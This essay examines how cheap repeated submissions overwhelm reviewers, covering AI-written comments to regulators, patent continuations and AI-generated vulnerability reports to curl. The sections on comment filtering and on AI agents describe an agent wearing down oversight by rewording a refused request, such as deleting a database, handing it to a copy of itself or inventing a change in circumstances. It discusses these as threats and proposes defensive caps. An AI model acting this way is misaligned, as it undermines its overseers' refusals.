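Federal agencies work under different rules from a regional board. The Administrative Procedure Act requires them to consider comments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, notes in *Tax Regulations* (2026) that the Act does not require agencies to change a rule in response to every comment. Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle public comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that it does not require agencies to take the volume of comments into account either.

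An agency has to address a technical flaw even if only one letter identifies it, but it has almost nothing to answer in a million letters that merely oppose the rule. *Lost in the Flood?*, a study of EPA rulemakings by the political scientist Steven Balla and colleagues, found that the agency was generally less responsive to mass campaigns than to other comments, which seems to reflect this difference. Campaigns can still be useful to their sponsors, who may want press coverage or the attention of legislators more than a change in the rule's wording. The industry's net-neutrality campaign, for example, also sent half a million fake letters to Congress.

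Mass comments are more likely to sway a board of politicians. No rule prevents a mayor or county supervisor from treating 20,000 emails as a sign of what voters want, and doing so is arguably part of the job. The emails can therefore influence the board without information capture, because members may react to the number of emails without reading them.

An agency has to process every comment it receives, even if it gives no weight to how many there are. According to Marcum and Paine, comments published on Regulations.gov, the website that most federal agencies share, averaged about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. The number of dockets did not grow to match, and most of the growth in comments came from a few dockets that each drew an enormous response. In GAO's random sample of ten proposed tax regulations, one drew 11,050 comments while four drew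 five or fewer.

### How much of it AI writes

The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, ran all 144 comments from two recent FCC proceedings through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classed 131 of them as fully human and only two as fully AI-generated, according to the institute's post *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote. In a filing by the satellite company Embratel, the opening sections, on matters such as foreign ownership, scored as human, while some of the more routine later sections scored as probably AI-written.

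These proceedings, on replacing old telephone networks and on satellite licensing, attracted mostly companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations. Nobody there had much to gain from sending thousands of letters, so the result is weak evidence about mass campaigns. The institute makes this point and adds that Pangram can mistake human text for AI text and vice versa.

In 2023 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, proposed rules on reporting sales of cryptocurrency and other digital assets. The proposal has 44,821 comments posted online. Some commenters said they had used AI, and GAO confirmed this from the docket. Others complained that AI-written submissions had "spammed" the agency and would make their own concerns harder to hear. IRS officials told GAO that AI writes a different comment for each person even when they are all making the same point. The IRS has no way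 to tell how many of the comments AI wrote.

Officials said that the flood of comments had not substantially delayed the rule and that they had enough staff at the time. They said the same of a proposed tax credit for clean hydrogen, which drew 29,989 comments after interest groups gave their members templates. But GAO concluded that the IRS risked being unprepared for the next large response. The agency's handbook does not cover mass campaigns or AI, and officials have not set how many comments count as a mass campaign. GAO recommended that Treasury and the IRS adopt a policy for identifying and documenting mass comments, including those written with AI. Treasury agreed with two of the report's six recommendations and disagreed with the other four.

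### Counting, grouping and checking identity

Until September 2026, anyone could inflate a docket's comment total on Regulations.gov with one comment. When a person attached a file, the form asked how many people or entities the comment represented and accepted answers as high as 999,999. The site then added that number to the total it displayed. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a land-management docket, where the total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

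Journalists had relied on these totals, reporting 500,000 comments on proposed changes to federal grant rules, while the docket contains about 165,000 posted comments. Marcum and Haddad also found a maintenance order for one model of Airbus aircraft with 656,575 comments listed as received and four posted. They cannot prove that anyone inflated that figure, but can think of no other explanation. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form on 4 September 2026. It did not correct the old totals, so the test docket still shows more than a million submissions.

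The fix makes the number of comments harder to fake but doesn't reduce how much agencies have to read. They reduce the reading mainly by grouping duplicates. The EPA, for example, posts one representative letter in place of thousands of identical ones. On a recent rule about which waters federal law protects, it received 121,798 comments and posted 2,095, including 47 letters that each represented a mass campaign.

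Reviewing the 44,821 comments on digital assets at five minutes each would take one person about two years of full-time work. If software could reduce them to 500 distinct texts, the same person could finish in little more than a week. The IRS has software that finds duplicates and near-duplicates. It helped with the digital-asset comments, but the IRS has used it on only about five proposed regulations. Officials sometimes find it slower than sorting comments by hand, because staff first have to upload the comments and set up accounts.

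A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (H.R. 9643, 2026), would make grouping a general practice. Sponsored by Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana, it would require agencies to identify and label mass comments where practicable. An agency could then post a single sample and note how many matching comments it had received. Agencies would also have a year to adopt a policy on computer-generated comments. The bill would not let agencies ignore mass comments, which it calls "a vital part of the regulatory process".

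Grouping comments by wording fails once every text is unique. The FCC's fakes were easy to produce because only the names had to vary, and the repeated wording gave investigators a pattern to look for. An AI model can write 20,000 letters that make the same argument with almost no sentences in common. Software that compares words would treat them as 20,000 separate comments, and the IRS holds that each unique comment needs consideration whether or not AI wrote it. An AI agent could get past a similar filter by rewording a request that its overseer had already refused.

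H.R. 9643 partly addresses this problem. It defines a mass comment as part of an organised submission of a large volume of "identical, or substantively identical" comments, so an agency could group letters by argument instead of by wording. Language models can do this sorting, but similar arguments do not show that anyone organised the letters, because strangers may independently object to the same cost. A letter may also repeat a familiar complaint and then mention a problem nobody else has noticed. The Administrative Procedure Act requires the agency to answer that point, but an agency that groups letters too broadly may miss it.

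Unique wording does not defeat checks on who sent a comment, but those checks have other weaknesses. Many of the industry's fake FCC comments would have passed a check that the named person exists, because they used real people's names and addresses. H.R. 9643 would have agencies verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each comment. That might stop a simple script, but a contractor could still pay people to submit comments under other people's names.

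Asking the named person works better in principle. Two county commissioners in North Carolina discovered that emails supporting a gas pipeline were not genuine when they replied to the constituents named as senders. People whose names appear on fake comments usually don't know the comments exist, so they don't raise a fire alarm until somebody asks them.

The South Coast check came too late and relied on people replying. An agency could accept each comment only after the sender clicked a link in a confirmation email. This would stop a campaign that used real people's email addresses without permission. A campaign that controlled the addresses could still confirm its own fakes, so the agency would also need an independent way to link each address to a person. The South Coast district is considering a secure comment portal and human verification for every submission.

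Each extra step also raises *c* for genuine commenters, who have less reason to persist than a paid campaign. Kelly Hickler, a planner quoted in Planning Magazine, worries that demands for personal data will put people off, and suggests asking for something small, such as a postcode. But a postcode is easy to invent. Plummer fears that fakes will make every comment less credible and that the defences against them will discourage real people from taking part.

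California has tried to exclude AI by law. Senate Bill 1159 removes AI systems from the definition of a "person" in several statutes, including the state's open-meeting and public-records laws, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis. The bill passed its final votes 74–0 and 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and became law on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy (2026), a site that tracks legislation. Its author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, argues that comments used to take some effort, which helped officials judge what mattered to people, and that AI can reduce that effort to zero.

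The law makes clear that an agency has no duties to a bot, but it does not help the agency recognise one. Senators raised this at a hearing, and Cabaldon replied that the bill created no new enforcement duties, according to a summary by Citizen Portal. A fake comment normally carries a human name, and a person who uses AI to express a genuine complaint is still a member of the public. The law would also do nothing about a campaign like the one aimed at the FCC, in which firms filed millions of fake comments without needing AI. An older California law requires some bots to disclose that they are bots, but it covers only attempts to sell something or influence an election, so it appears not to apply to comments sent to a regulator.

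Agencies could also use AI to read AI-written comments. GAO did something similar in its audit, using a language model to summarise public suggestions about which tax regulations the government should write next. The IRS had no AI system for analysing comments as of January 2026, though some of its offices had discussed developing one. Its lawyers say they would first have to determine whether such analysis would satisfy the agency's legal duty to consider comments.

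## Patent examination: applicants who can always ask again

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time. In the United States, an application can stay open for as long as the applicant keeps filing papers and paying fees. The applicant has a lot to gain from a patent, while the people who would pay for a bad one, through higher prices or licence fees, rarely know the application exists. Only the applicant and an examiner take part, so the examiner has to be "both judge and devil's advocate", as Lemley (2001) put it in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*.

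### How an examiner works

An application ends with a list of claims, which define what the patent would cover. A supervisor at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) assigns the application, usually at random, to an examiner in the relevant technical field. The examiner searches for prior art, the earlier patents and publications that might show the invention is not new or would have been obvious to a specialist, then writes to accept or reject the claims. After a rejection, the applicant can argue back or narrow the claims, and the examiner either allows the patent or issues a "final rejection". On average, an examiner spends about 18 hours on an application, spread over two or three years.

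The USPTO sets examiners' hours per application by field and pay grade. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner gets 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14, as Frakes and Wasserman (2017) report in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners...*. For compound tools, among the simplest, the figures are 19.7 and 10.2.

Examiners must earn a quota of credits, which the USPTO monitors every two weeks. Each application is worth at most two. Examiners used to get one for the first letter and the other when the applicant got a patent or abandoned the case. Since 2010 they have also been able to earn part of the credit from final rejections and interviews. Examiners appear to respond to these rules. In October 2025 the USPTO began crediting only one interview per application, and repeat interviews fell from about 33 per cent of all interviews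 to 28 or 29 per cent, according to Juristat's *How Patent Prosecution Strategies and Behaviors Are Evolving Amidst a Changing USPTO*.

The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who cannot find a reason to reject it in the time available is supposed to grant it. Examiners must give written reasons for a rejection but almost none for an allowance.

After a final rejection, an applicant can appeal or file a request for continued examination, which reopens the application with the same examiner. The applicant can also file a continuation, a new application on the same invention that keeps the original filing date and may reach a different examiner. An applicant can file any number of these requests and continuations.

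### What shorter hours do to scrutiny

Each promotion cuts an examiner's hours per application by roughly 10 to 15 per cent, because experienced examiners are expected to work faster. Frakes and Wasserman used these cuts to test whether time affects decisions. They collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012, and identified the grades of about 9,000 examiners from staff lists. They compared each examiner's decisions with that examiner's own decisions at lower grades, so the results do not simply reflect some examiners being more lenient than others. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random, so promoted examiners should not have been getting better applications.

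The table shows the estimated change as an examiner rises from GS-7 to GS-14 and loses about half the hours.

| Measure | Average | Change | Change, allowing separately for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 68% | +18.6 points | +10.3 points |
| Share of cited prior art that the examiner found | 55% | −5.1 points | −2.0 points |
| Obviousness as a share of rejections | 45% | −5.0 points | −4.6 points |
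| US patents that Europe and Japan also allowed | 44% | not reported | −7.0 points |

The fall in obviousness rejections is consistent with examiners being short of time. An examiner can show that an invention is not new with one earlier document that contains all of it, but showing that it is obvious usually requires combining several documents, which takes longer. The prior art figure is a cruder measure of how much examiners search, because it covers only applications that became patents.

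Promotion changes more than the hours allotted to each application. Senior examiners gain the right to sign off their own decisions, so they may grant more because nobody is checking. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no such right, and careless examiners would have no particular reason to neglect obviousness more than other grounds for rejection. Higher pay is not a good explanation either, since raises within a grade did not lead to more grants. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors might still informally relax their review with each promotion.

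To judge whether the extra patents were weaker, the study looked at about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to be approved by both offices than patents granted by GS-7 examiners. If the extra patents lowered the average quality of those granted, they must have been below average themselves. This doesn't prove that they were invalid, because a foreign refusal is only a rough guide to what a US examiner with more time would have decided.

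Examiners didn't become steadily more lenient with years in the job. Within a grade, their grant rates eventually fell, and after nine years at GS-14 they were more than 5 points lower than just after the promotion. Long service therefore seems to have made examiners better at finding reasons to reject, until the next promotion took away some of the time they needed. (Scrutiny that falls within a single session is a separate problem.)

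### Wearing an examiner down

Frakes and Wasserman measured only the effect of time. Lemley and Moore (2004), in *Ending Abuse of Patent Continuations*, argued that repeated requests also lead to bad patents, because examiners eventually give in. Examiners get little credit for arguing with the same applicant again, and no number of rejections can stop a determined applicant from asking again. The applications with the most continuations also tend to have the most claims and prior art, so they are the ones examiners least want to see again.

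This argument is based on examiners' incentives, and Lemley and Moore did not measure whether examiners gave in. Some commentators told them that examiners might welcome continuations because they could earn new credits on familiar material. They replied that patents based on continuations took 1.86 years to issue after the latest filing, almost as long as the 1.96 years for original applications, so examiners probably forget the case in between. But applications spend most of that time waiting, so it is weak evidence of how much work the examiner had to do. Examiners also earned credit when an applicant abandoned one application to file another. The pressure to give in was therefore probably weaker than Lemley and Moore suggest.

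There is better evidence that persistence helps applicants. Historically, 60 to 65 per cent of applications led to patents. When Cecil Quillen and colleagues counted an application and its refilings as one chain, the figure was over 85 per cent. Some of those applicants may have worn down an examiner, but others will have used the process as intended, by narrowing their claims to something they deserved.

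Mistakes on continuations may also be unusually harmful. Lemley and Moore examined all 2.2 million patents issued from 1976 to 2000 and found that 23 per cent grew out of an earlier application, but that these made up 52 per cent of litigated patents. Continuations may not be the cause, since owners fight hardest over their most valuable inventions and also refile most often to protect them.

### The arithmetic of repetition

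Suppose each review wrongly approves a bad request with probability *q*, and each is independent of the others. The chance of at least one approval in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With an error rate *q* of 5 per cent, fourteen attempts have about a 51 per cent chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.95^14). Halving the error rate to 2.5 per cent only delays the point where success becomes more likely than not, from the fourteenth attempt to the twenty-eighth. More careful reviewers are therefore a weak defence if another attempt takes almost no effort.

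If one examiner handles every attempt, the result depends on how each refusal affects the next decision. Each row below starts with a 5 per cent chance of a wrong approval.

| Effect of earlier refusals | Chance of approval within 14 attempts |
|---|---|
| None, because each reviewer starts afresh | 51% |
| The examiner always repeats the first decision | 5% |
| Each refusal halves the chance of a wrong approval next time | 10% |
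| Each refusal adds one percentage point to that chance | 82% |

In the third row, the chance stays below 10 per cent however long the applicant continues. The last row represents an examiner whom the applicant is wearing down, and the chance passes 50 per cent at the eighth attempt. A request for continued examination goes back to someone who could remember the case. A continuation is closer to the first row if the original examiner has left or forgotten the case.

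The formula also treats each attempt as identical, but applicants learn from a rejection. They may fix the fault or find wording that hides it.

A right to ask again has benefits too, because reviewers sometimes refuse good requests. If they wrongly refuse 20 per cent of good requests and wrongly approve 5 per cent of bad ones, a second independent review reduces wrongful refusals to 4 per cent but raises wrongful approvals to just under 10 per cent. A third reduces wrongful refusals only from 4 to 0.8 per cent and raises wrongful approvals to 14 per cent. With these invented figures, one further chance is probably worth allowing, but the case for each later one weakens quickly.

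### The case for light review

Lemley accepted that the USPTO grants many bad patents and that examiners have a strong incentive to give in to persistent applicants. But he argued in 2001 that examining applications more carefully would probably waste money, because few patents ever matter. He calculated that at most about 2 per cent of patents are ever litigated and less than 0.2 per cent go to trial. He guessed that about 5 per cent are either litigated or earn royalties without a lawsuit. Owners let nearly two-thirds lapse early by not paying the renewal fees.

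If 2 per cent of patents reach litigation, spending an extra $1,000 on examining each patent costs $50,000 for each litigated patent. Lemley thought it cheaper to leave the detailed work to the lawyers and experts in those few cases, who may spend hundreds or thousands of hours on it. Courts catch many of the mistakes. In cases that reached a final judgment on validity, they held 46 per cent of the patents invalid.

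Lemley's argument relies on somebody challenging the bad patents that matter. In 2004 Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges saw a "grave imbalance of incentives" between a patent's owner and a potential challenger (quoted in IPBiz, *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO*, 2004). One reason to expect this imbalance is free-riding. A company that gets a patent struck down pays for the lawsuit, but all its competitors share the benefit. A potential challenger may prefer to buy a licence and pass the cost on to its customers.

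Whether light review saves money also depends on how many disputes better examination would prevent. In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Wasserman and Frakes (2019) used new estimates of the effects of examiners' time and found, contrary to Lemley, that giving examiners more time would save more in litigation and application costs than it would add to the USPTO's spending. Lemley, writing with Moore, recognised that his argument fits continuations poorly, because owners of continuation patents are much more likely to go to court. A sensible version of light review would apply more scrutiny to applicants who keep coming back.

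### More hours, caps and fees

Frakes and Wasserman estimated in 2017 that giving every examiner as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner gets would lower the grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or roughly 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. But unless the USPTO hired more people, it would also decide fewer applications, and it already had 776,995 waiting for a first examination in April 2026 (USPTO, 2026). With more time, examiners would make fewer errors on each attempt, but there would still be no limit on how many times applicants could try.

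The USPTO tried to limit attempts directly. In January 2006 it proposed requiring anyone who filed a second continuation or request for continued examination to show why they could not have made their new argument earlier. Patently-O's *Patent Office Proposes Sweeping Changes to Examination Rules (Comments Welcome)* (2006) credited Lemley and Moore's evidence with encouraging the proposal. The final rules, published in August 2007, would have let an applicant file two continuations and one request for continued examination before having to explain this. The inventor Triantafyllos Tafas and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline sued, and a federal court in Virginia blocked the rules on 31 October, the day before they were to take effect. The court later held that the USPTO had exceeded its rulemaking powers, and the agency withdrew the rules in 2009 while the case was on appeal.

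Lemley and Moore considered abolishing continuations but thought this "likely overkill", because few applicants severely abused them. They preferred that applicants settle disputes over whether they deserve a patent on appeal, where someone argues against the applicant and an applicant who loses gets nothing.

Another approach is to penalise delay. For applications filed since June 1995, a patent generally lasts until 20 years after the first filing date, instead of 17 years after the grant, so each extra year of argument usually shortens the protection. Stuart Graham and David Mowery found that continuations fell from about 30 per cent of applications in the mid-1990s to 20 per cent by the end of the decade. The change in the law probably contributed, but a rush to file before the deadline had inflated the earlier figure.

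Since 19 January 2025 the USPTO has also charged extra for late continuations and similar filings. The surcharge is $2,700 from six years after the earliest filing date the applicant relies on, and $4,000 after nine years. A continuation filed after nine years therefore costs $6,000 instead of $2,000, as Teska calculated in *Continuing Patent Applications*. Lerner David's *Patent Fee Adjustments for Fiscal Year 2025* notes that about 19.7 per cent of such filings in the 2022 financial year would have been late enough to incur the surcharge.

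The surcharge depends on lateness, not on the number of attempts, so an applicant who files five continuations in five years pays no surcharge. The European Patent Office comes closer to charging for repetition. According to Mintz (2024), it charges a fee on second and later generations of divisional applications (which split off part of an earlier one), and the fee rises with each generation. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *New Patent Fee Increases Set to Take Effect in Early January* reports that the USPTO now charges more for a second or later request for continued examination than for a first, but dropped a proposed higher fee for the third. The law may discourage the agency from going much further. Patently-O's *USPTO Implements Substantial Fee Increases for 2025* (2024) notes that the statute allows it to set fees "only to recover the aggregate estimated costs" of its work, and does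 not mention changing applicants' behaviour.

The clearest effect reported so far is a rush to file before the surcharges began, which Stites & Harbison's *USPTO’s New Continuation Fees Prompt Strategic Shifts and Raise Pendency Concerns* describes. The backlog has fallen since peaking at 837,928 that month, but the rush may have raised the peak, and the USPTO has also been completing first examinations faster than new applications arrive. Neither the rush nor the smaller backlog shows that applicants now file fewer late continuations. The fees will probably deter applicants who expect little from another patent, but they are unlikely to stop one who hopes to use it against a profitable competitor.

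### When an AI agent resubmits a refused request

An AI agent could make fourteen requests to delete a database in a few minutes, for less than a dollar. A fee would have to be large enough for the person paying the agent's bills to notice. A cap on requests is simpler, because the agent's operator can write one into the software without new legal powers. After a second refusal, for example, only a person could reopen the question.

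The cap has to apply to the action, because an agent can reword a request or pass it to a copy of itself. If the system counts attempts to delete a particular database, a new explanation or a new agent does not reset the count. An agent could obey a limit on simultaneous requests, like those some software projects place on code submissions, and still ask for the same thing every hour.

Reviewers also need to see the earlier refusals and the reasons for them. If each request goes to whoever is on duty, without its history, the reviews are independent, as the formula assumes. An automated reviewer with no record of past requests has the same weakness. One further attempt may be worth allowing, but the agent should have to state what has changed since the refusal, a condition suggested by the 2006 patent proposal. The reviewer should check that statement, because an agent can invent a change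 as easily as it can reword a request.

Lemley's case for light review applies to agents only where someone can correct a mistake later. Quick approval may be reasonable for edits to a draft whose earlier versions are saved, but it is much harder to defend for a payment to a stranger or the deletion of the only backup, because the harm may be done before anyone looks again.

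## Volunteer maintainers of curl and matplotlib facing AI-assisted submissions

Patent applicants pay for each attempt, and the USPTO can hire more examiners when its queue grows. Submitting a security report to curl, a free program for moving data across networks, costs nothing, and only a handful of people are available to read the reports. Curl's maintainers estimate that there are perhaps thirty billion copies, in phones, cars, televisions and printers. Almost everyone has a small stake in its security, but few people have heard of it.

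Curl is open source, so anyone may read its code and propose changes, and the maintainers decide which to accept. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project thirty years ago, works on it full time, funded by companies that buy support contracts. Many of his colleagues fit it around other work, and some may have only three hours a week for it.

### How curl handles a security report

The maintainers drop other work to deal with a possible vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker could use to do harm. They can fix an ordinary bug, which just makes the program misbehave, whenever they like.

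*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl handled security reports when three or four arrived each week. Reporters wrote privately to the project through HackerOne, a website that manages such reports for many organisations. One of the seven members of the security team usually replied within an hour. Several members then checked the claim, which took from hours to days. They rejected most reports. If they confirmed a flaw, they rated its severity, wrote a fix and published an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

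From April 2019 curl also offered a bounty for genuine vulnerabilities. It ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), a report on a talk by Stenberg. A one-in-thirty chance of the smallest payment is worth about $17. That would not repay a day spent studying the code, but it might tempt someone who only has to ask a chatbot for a flaw and submit the answer.

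### The false reports of 2025

The team had confirmed more than 15 per cent of the reports it received in earlier years, but the share fell below 5 per cent in 2025. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of that year's submissions were "AI slop", a common term for worthless AI-generated material. Other reports were just as poor but not obviously machine-made, and Stenberg suspected that AI had misled the people who wrote them too.

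Each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. When 5 per cent of reports were confirmed, the team had to read twenty for every genuine vulnerability, which would take 30 to 240 person-hours. At 15 per cent, it would take 10 to 80.

Slop took so long to reject because it could look convincing. A report in May 2025 described a new kind of attack and included fake test output, and the function it blamed did not exist. Stenberg told his audience that he had wasted far too much time on it. In December 2023, he had already read one piece of code three times in nineteen minutes, looking for a flaw that was not there. He wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024) that crude rubbish is quick to discard but better rubbish takes longer. The reports also grew longer. Stenberg's weekly email of 27 December 2025 mentions one of 736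 lines.

The team tried several defences that took little effort. It required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, and people answered honestly for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. The team banned offenders, and HackerOne lowered the reputation score of anyone whose report the team rejected as invalid, but people could escape both penalties by opening a new account the next day. The team also ridiculed slop in public, which put off some people but not enough. These measures did not stop the flood of reports or raise their quality. New identities were too easy to get, as they were for people who submitted fake comments to regulators.

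### Ending the bounty

The curl project stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg said he wanted to remove the incentive to submit "made up lies". But in almost seven years the bounty had paid researchers more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and ending it risked losing skilled researchers along with careless ones.

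The project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, where it keeps its code. But GitHub emailed confidential reports in full, and the team could not label reports as slop there, publish rejected ones or discuss a report without the reporter seeing. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without payments.

The team ended the bounty and changed websites at the same time, so the effect of ending the bounty is hard to judge. Reports fell at first, but Stenberg warned in an email of 12 February 2026 that the new website might have caused a temporary lull. After the team returned to HackerOne, reports rose to about twice the 2025 rate, so ending the bounty did not reduce the volume for long.

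Bounty payments do not fully explain the flood of reports. According to HackerOne's figures, other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no meaningful increase over the year in which curl's reports rose sharply. At Stenberg's talk, someone from a project that had never paid a bounty said its reports had risen by 600 per cent.

Quality changed much more than volume. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) put the confirmed share at 15 to 16 per cent and said that slop was no longer a problem. Ending the payments may have driven away some careless reporters, but better AI tools were probably the main cause. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend, and it is unlikely that all of those projects had recently ended a bounty.

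The results showed no loss of skilled researchers. Stenberg wrote in an email on 13 March that not one reporter had questioned the lack of a reward. The team was soon confirming vulnerabilities at a record rate.

### Why accurate reports can be harder to handle

By May, more than one report was arriving each day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg writes in *The pressure* (2026) that he was spending almost all his days on them and that his wife had for the first time raised concerns about his working hours.

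Maintainers are done with a false report once they reject it, but after confirming a real one they still have to rate the flaw, write a fix, find out when the flaw entered the code and publish an explanation. They also adapt fixes to older versions of curl for paying customers. According to the slides for Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), each report takes hours to days and better reports take longer, although the fix itself is usually quick.

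To see how much difference this could make, suppose the team spends 4 hours on each report it rejects and 20 on each one it confirms. These hours are invented, but the number of reports and the share confirmed are close to Stenberg's figures.

| | Late 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | 3.5 | 7 |
| Share confirmed | 5% | 15% |
| Hours a week on rejected reports | 13.3 | 23.8 |
| Hours a week on confirmed reports | 3.5 | 21.0 |
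| Total hours a week | 16.8 | 44.8 |

The number of reports doubles, but the work grows 2.7 times because the team confirms six times as many vulnerabilities. Filtering also becomes less useful. A filter that removed every false report without taking any of the team's time would have saved about four-fifths of the work in 2025. In 2026, it would still leave 21 hours of work a week, more than the team's entire weekly workload in 2025.

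About 43 per cent of the 2026 reports described a real bug that was not a vulnerability, and the maintainers had to understand each bug to know this. AI tools are good at finding such borderline cases because they try combinations of settings that hardly anyone would use.

How a reporter labels a bug also affects the burden on maintainers. In September the security firm Aisle sent curl a separate list of 160 problems that it said were not vulnerabilities. The maintainers picked from it in whatever order they liked, with no deadline, as Stenberg describes in his email of 25 September. If Aisle had called them vulnerabilities, the team would have felt obliged to assess all 160 promptly.

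Finding flaws has become much cheaper than checking them. On one of his slides, Stenberg quotes the company Contrast Security on an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings in a large business application. At half an hour per finding, the labour to review them came to $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan, not including any fixes.

### Why not ignore the reports, or charge for them?

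Opponents of AI often advise Stenberg to ignore anything made with it. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) replies that the reports are now "typically accurate and correct", so ignoring them would leave users exposed to real flaws. All of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI to some extent, so a ban on AI would have excluded them all.

The project has no legal duty to fix its code, but some maintainers sell support that includes secure releases, and customers buy it because of curl's record. If the project refused to list a genuine vulnerability, somebody else would list it through the CVE programme's appeals process.

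In the autumn, Anthropic reported a flaw that showed the danger of ignoring reports. The curl team rated it "high", the first such rating since October 2023, and with enough bad luck it could let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the team brought its next release forward to fix the flaw.

Other people have suggested charging reporters a small fee. Stenberg objects that international payments, refunds and disputes would create more work, and that a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings. In 2025 he called the idea "rather hostile" for a project that tries to be open to everyone. He conceded that it would probably slow the reports considerably, and he has not ruled it out.

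One version of the fee would be refunded if the report was accurate. That might have worked in 2025, when nearly all the reports were false, but it would do little to deter a large number of accurate ones. A non-refundable fee would apply to accurate reports too, but a well-funded security firm might pay it as readily as a drug company pays the USPTO's surcharge.

### Closing the inbox for July

The team then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that the pause would run from 1 July until the morning of 3 August and cover both HackerOne and email. People could still submit ordinary bug reports and code changes, and customers with support contracts would still get help. The team also delayed its next release by two weeks.

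Vulnerability reports fell almost to zero. One reached Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he writes that the maintainers felt relieved almost immediately, and that they travelled, rested and returned to neglected code. The queue of ordinary issues grew during the month but later shrank to its usual size.

Users bore the main risk, because a flaw found in early July could remain unfixed for an extra month. Before the break, someone reminded Stenberg that the CVE programme's rules require an answer within 72 hours for some critical vulnerabilities. He thought another body in the programme could handle such a case if necessary, and none arose. When the pause ended, he could not say whether attackers had benefited, but thought it unlikely.

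The maintainers feared a rush of saved-up reports in August, but Stenberg wrote in an email on 23 August that reports were only trickling in. By 5 September the team had a long queue, mostly from Aisle. In an email on 13 September, Stenberg wrote that he had cleared the queue, with thirteen vulnerabilities confirmed, and that another wave had then arrived. By 18 September curl had published 45 vulnerabilities that year and had 20 more waiting, compared with a May forecast of 55 for the whole year. The pause gave the maintainers a rest, but there is no sign that it had a lasting effect on the volume or quality of reports.

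No company bought a support contract out of worry during the pause, even though a contract would have kept its access open. Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried. Free-riding is a less convincing explanation than usual, because the contract, like the medical journal in Olson's example, offered something that non-payers could not have. In September the project began selling another such benefit, older versions of curl with all known security fixes added.

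### Two open pull requests per person

A pull request is a proposed code change that a maintainer reviews before accepting it. In January 2026 Stenberg said that AI-written pull requests were not a problem for curl, because about 200 automated checks could reject bad ones before a person spent time on them. By October the number of AI-assisted requests was rising steeply. Many came with long AI-generated explanations, and Stenberg suspected that some contributors did not understand their own changes.

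The project responded by limiting each contributor to two open pull requests at a time. Stenberg wrote in an email of 24 October that the limit applies whether or not the contributor uses AI, so nobody has to work out who used it. The limit takes little effort to enforce, but it also slows down good contributors.

The limit of two open requests per contributor does not cap how many requests a person can make in total, because they can open another as soon as a maintainer accepts or rejects one. It also does not cap the number of contributors. More than 200 people had code accepted by late November, and at two requests each they could have more than 400 open at once.

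As of 5 December, Stenberg was still reporting growth in pull requests. He welcomed the help but was spending more of his time reviewing it. The limit may have prevented a few people from filling the queue, but it did not reverse the rise, and its effect on quality is unclear.

### Moving minor vulnerabilities into public view

For several days in late October, the curl team received about ten new vulnerability reports a day. In response, it required reporters to submit flaws of low or medium severity openly on GitHub from 26 October, and kept only those rated high or critical private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, notes that over 90 per cent of submissions in recent years were below high severity.

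He admits that publicity does not reduce the work on each report, but he hopes that more people will share that work. Outsiders can now question a severity rating, propose a fix or check whether the fix misses a similar flaw elsewhere. A label marks each report that the team is still assessing, and *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) invites anyone to comment on it. Esteban and Ray expected large groups to do well in this situation, because each person can make a small contribution that counts.

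The drawback is that attackers can read about minor flaws before users have the fix. A reporter could also reveal a serious flaw by mistaking it for a minor one. Stenberg considers this unlikely, since reporters practically never understate what they have found.

The early signs are mixed. In the week to 21 November the project received eight new reports and confirmed none, according to Stenberg's email of that date. Rejected reports were already on GitHub, so the team could turn them into ordinary bug reports with very little effort. Newcomers were also taking on public issues, and five of them had made at least ten accepted changes that year. But one quiet week proves little, and by early December Stenberg was again calling the number of reports "quite large". He could no longer count them easily because most now went straight to GitHub.

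### The scan that curl invited

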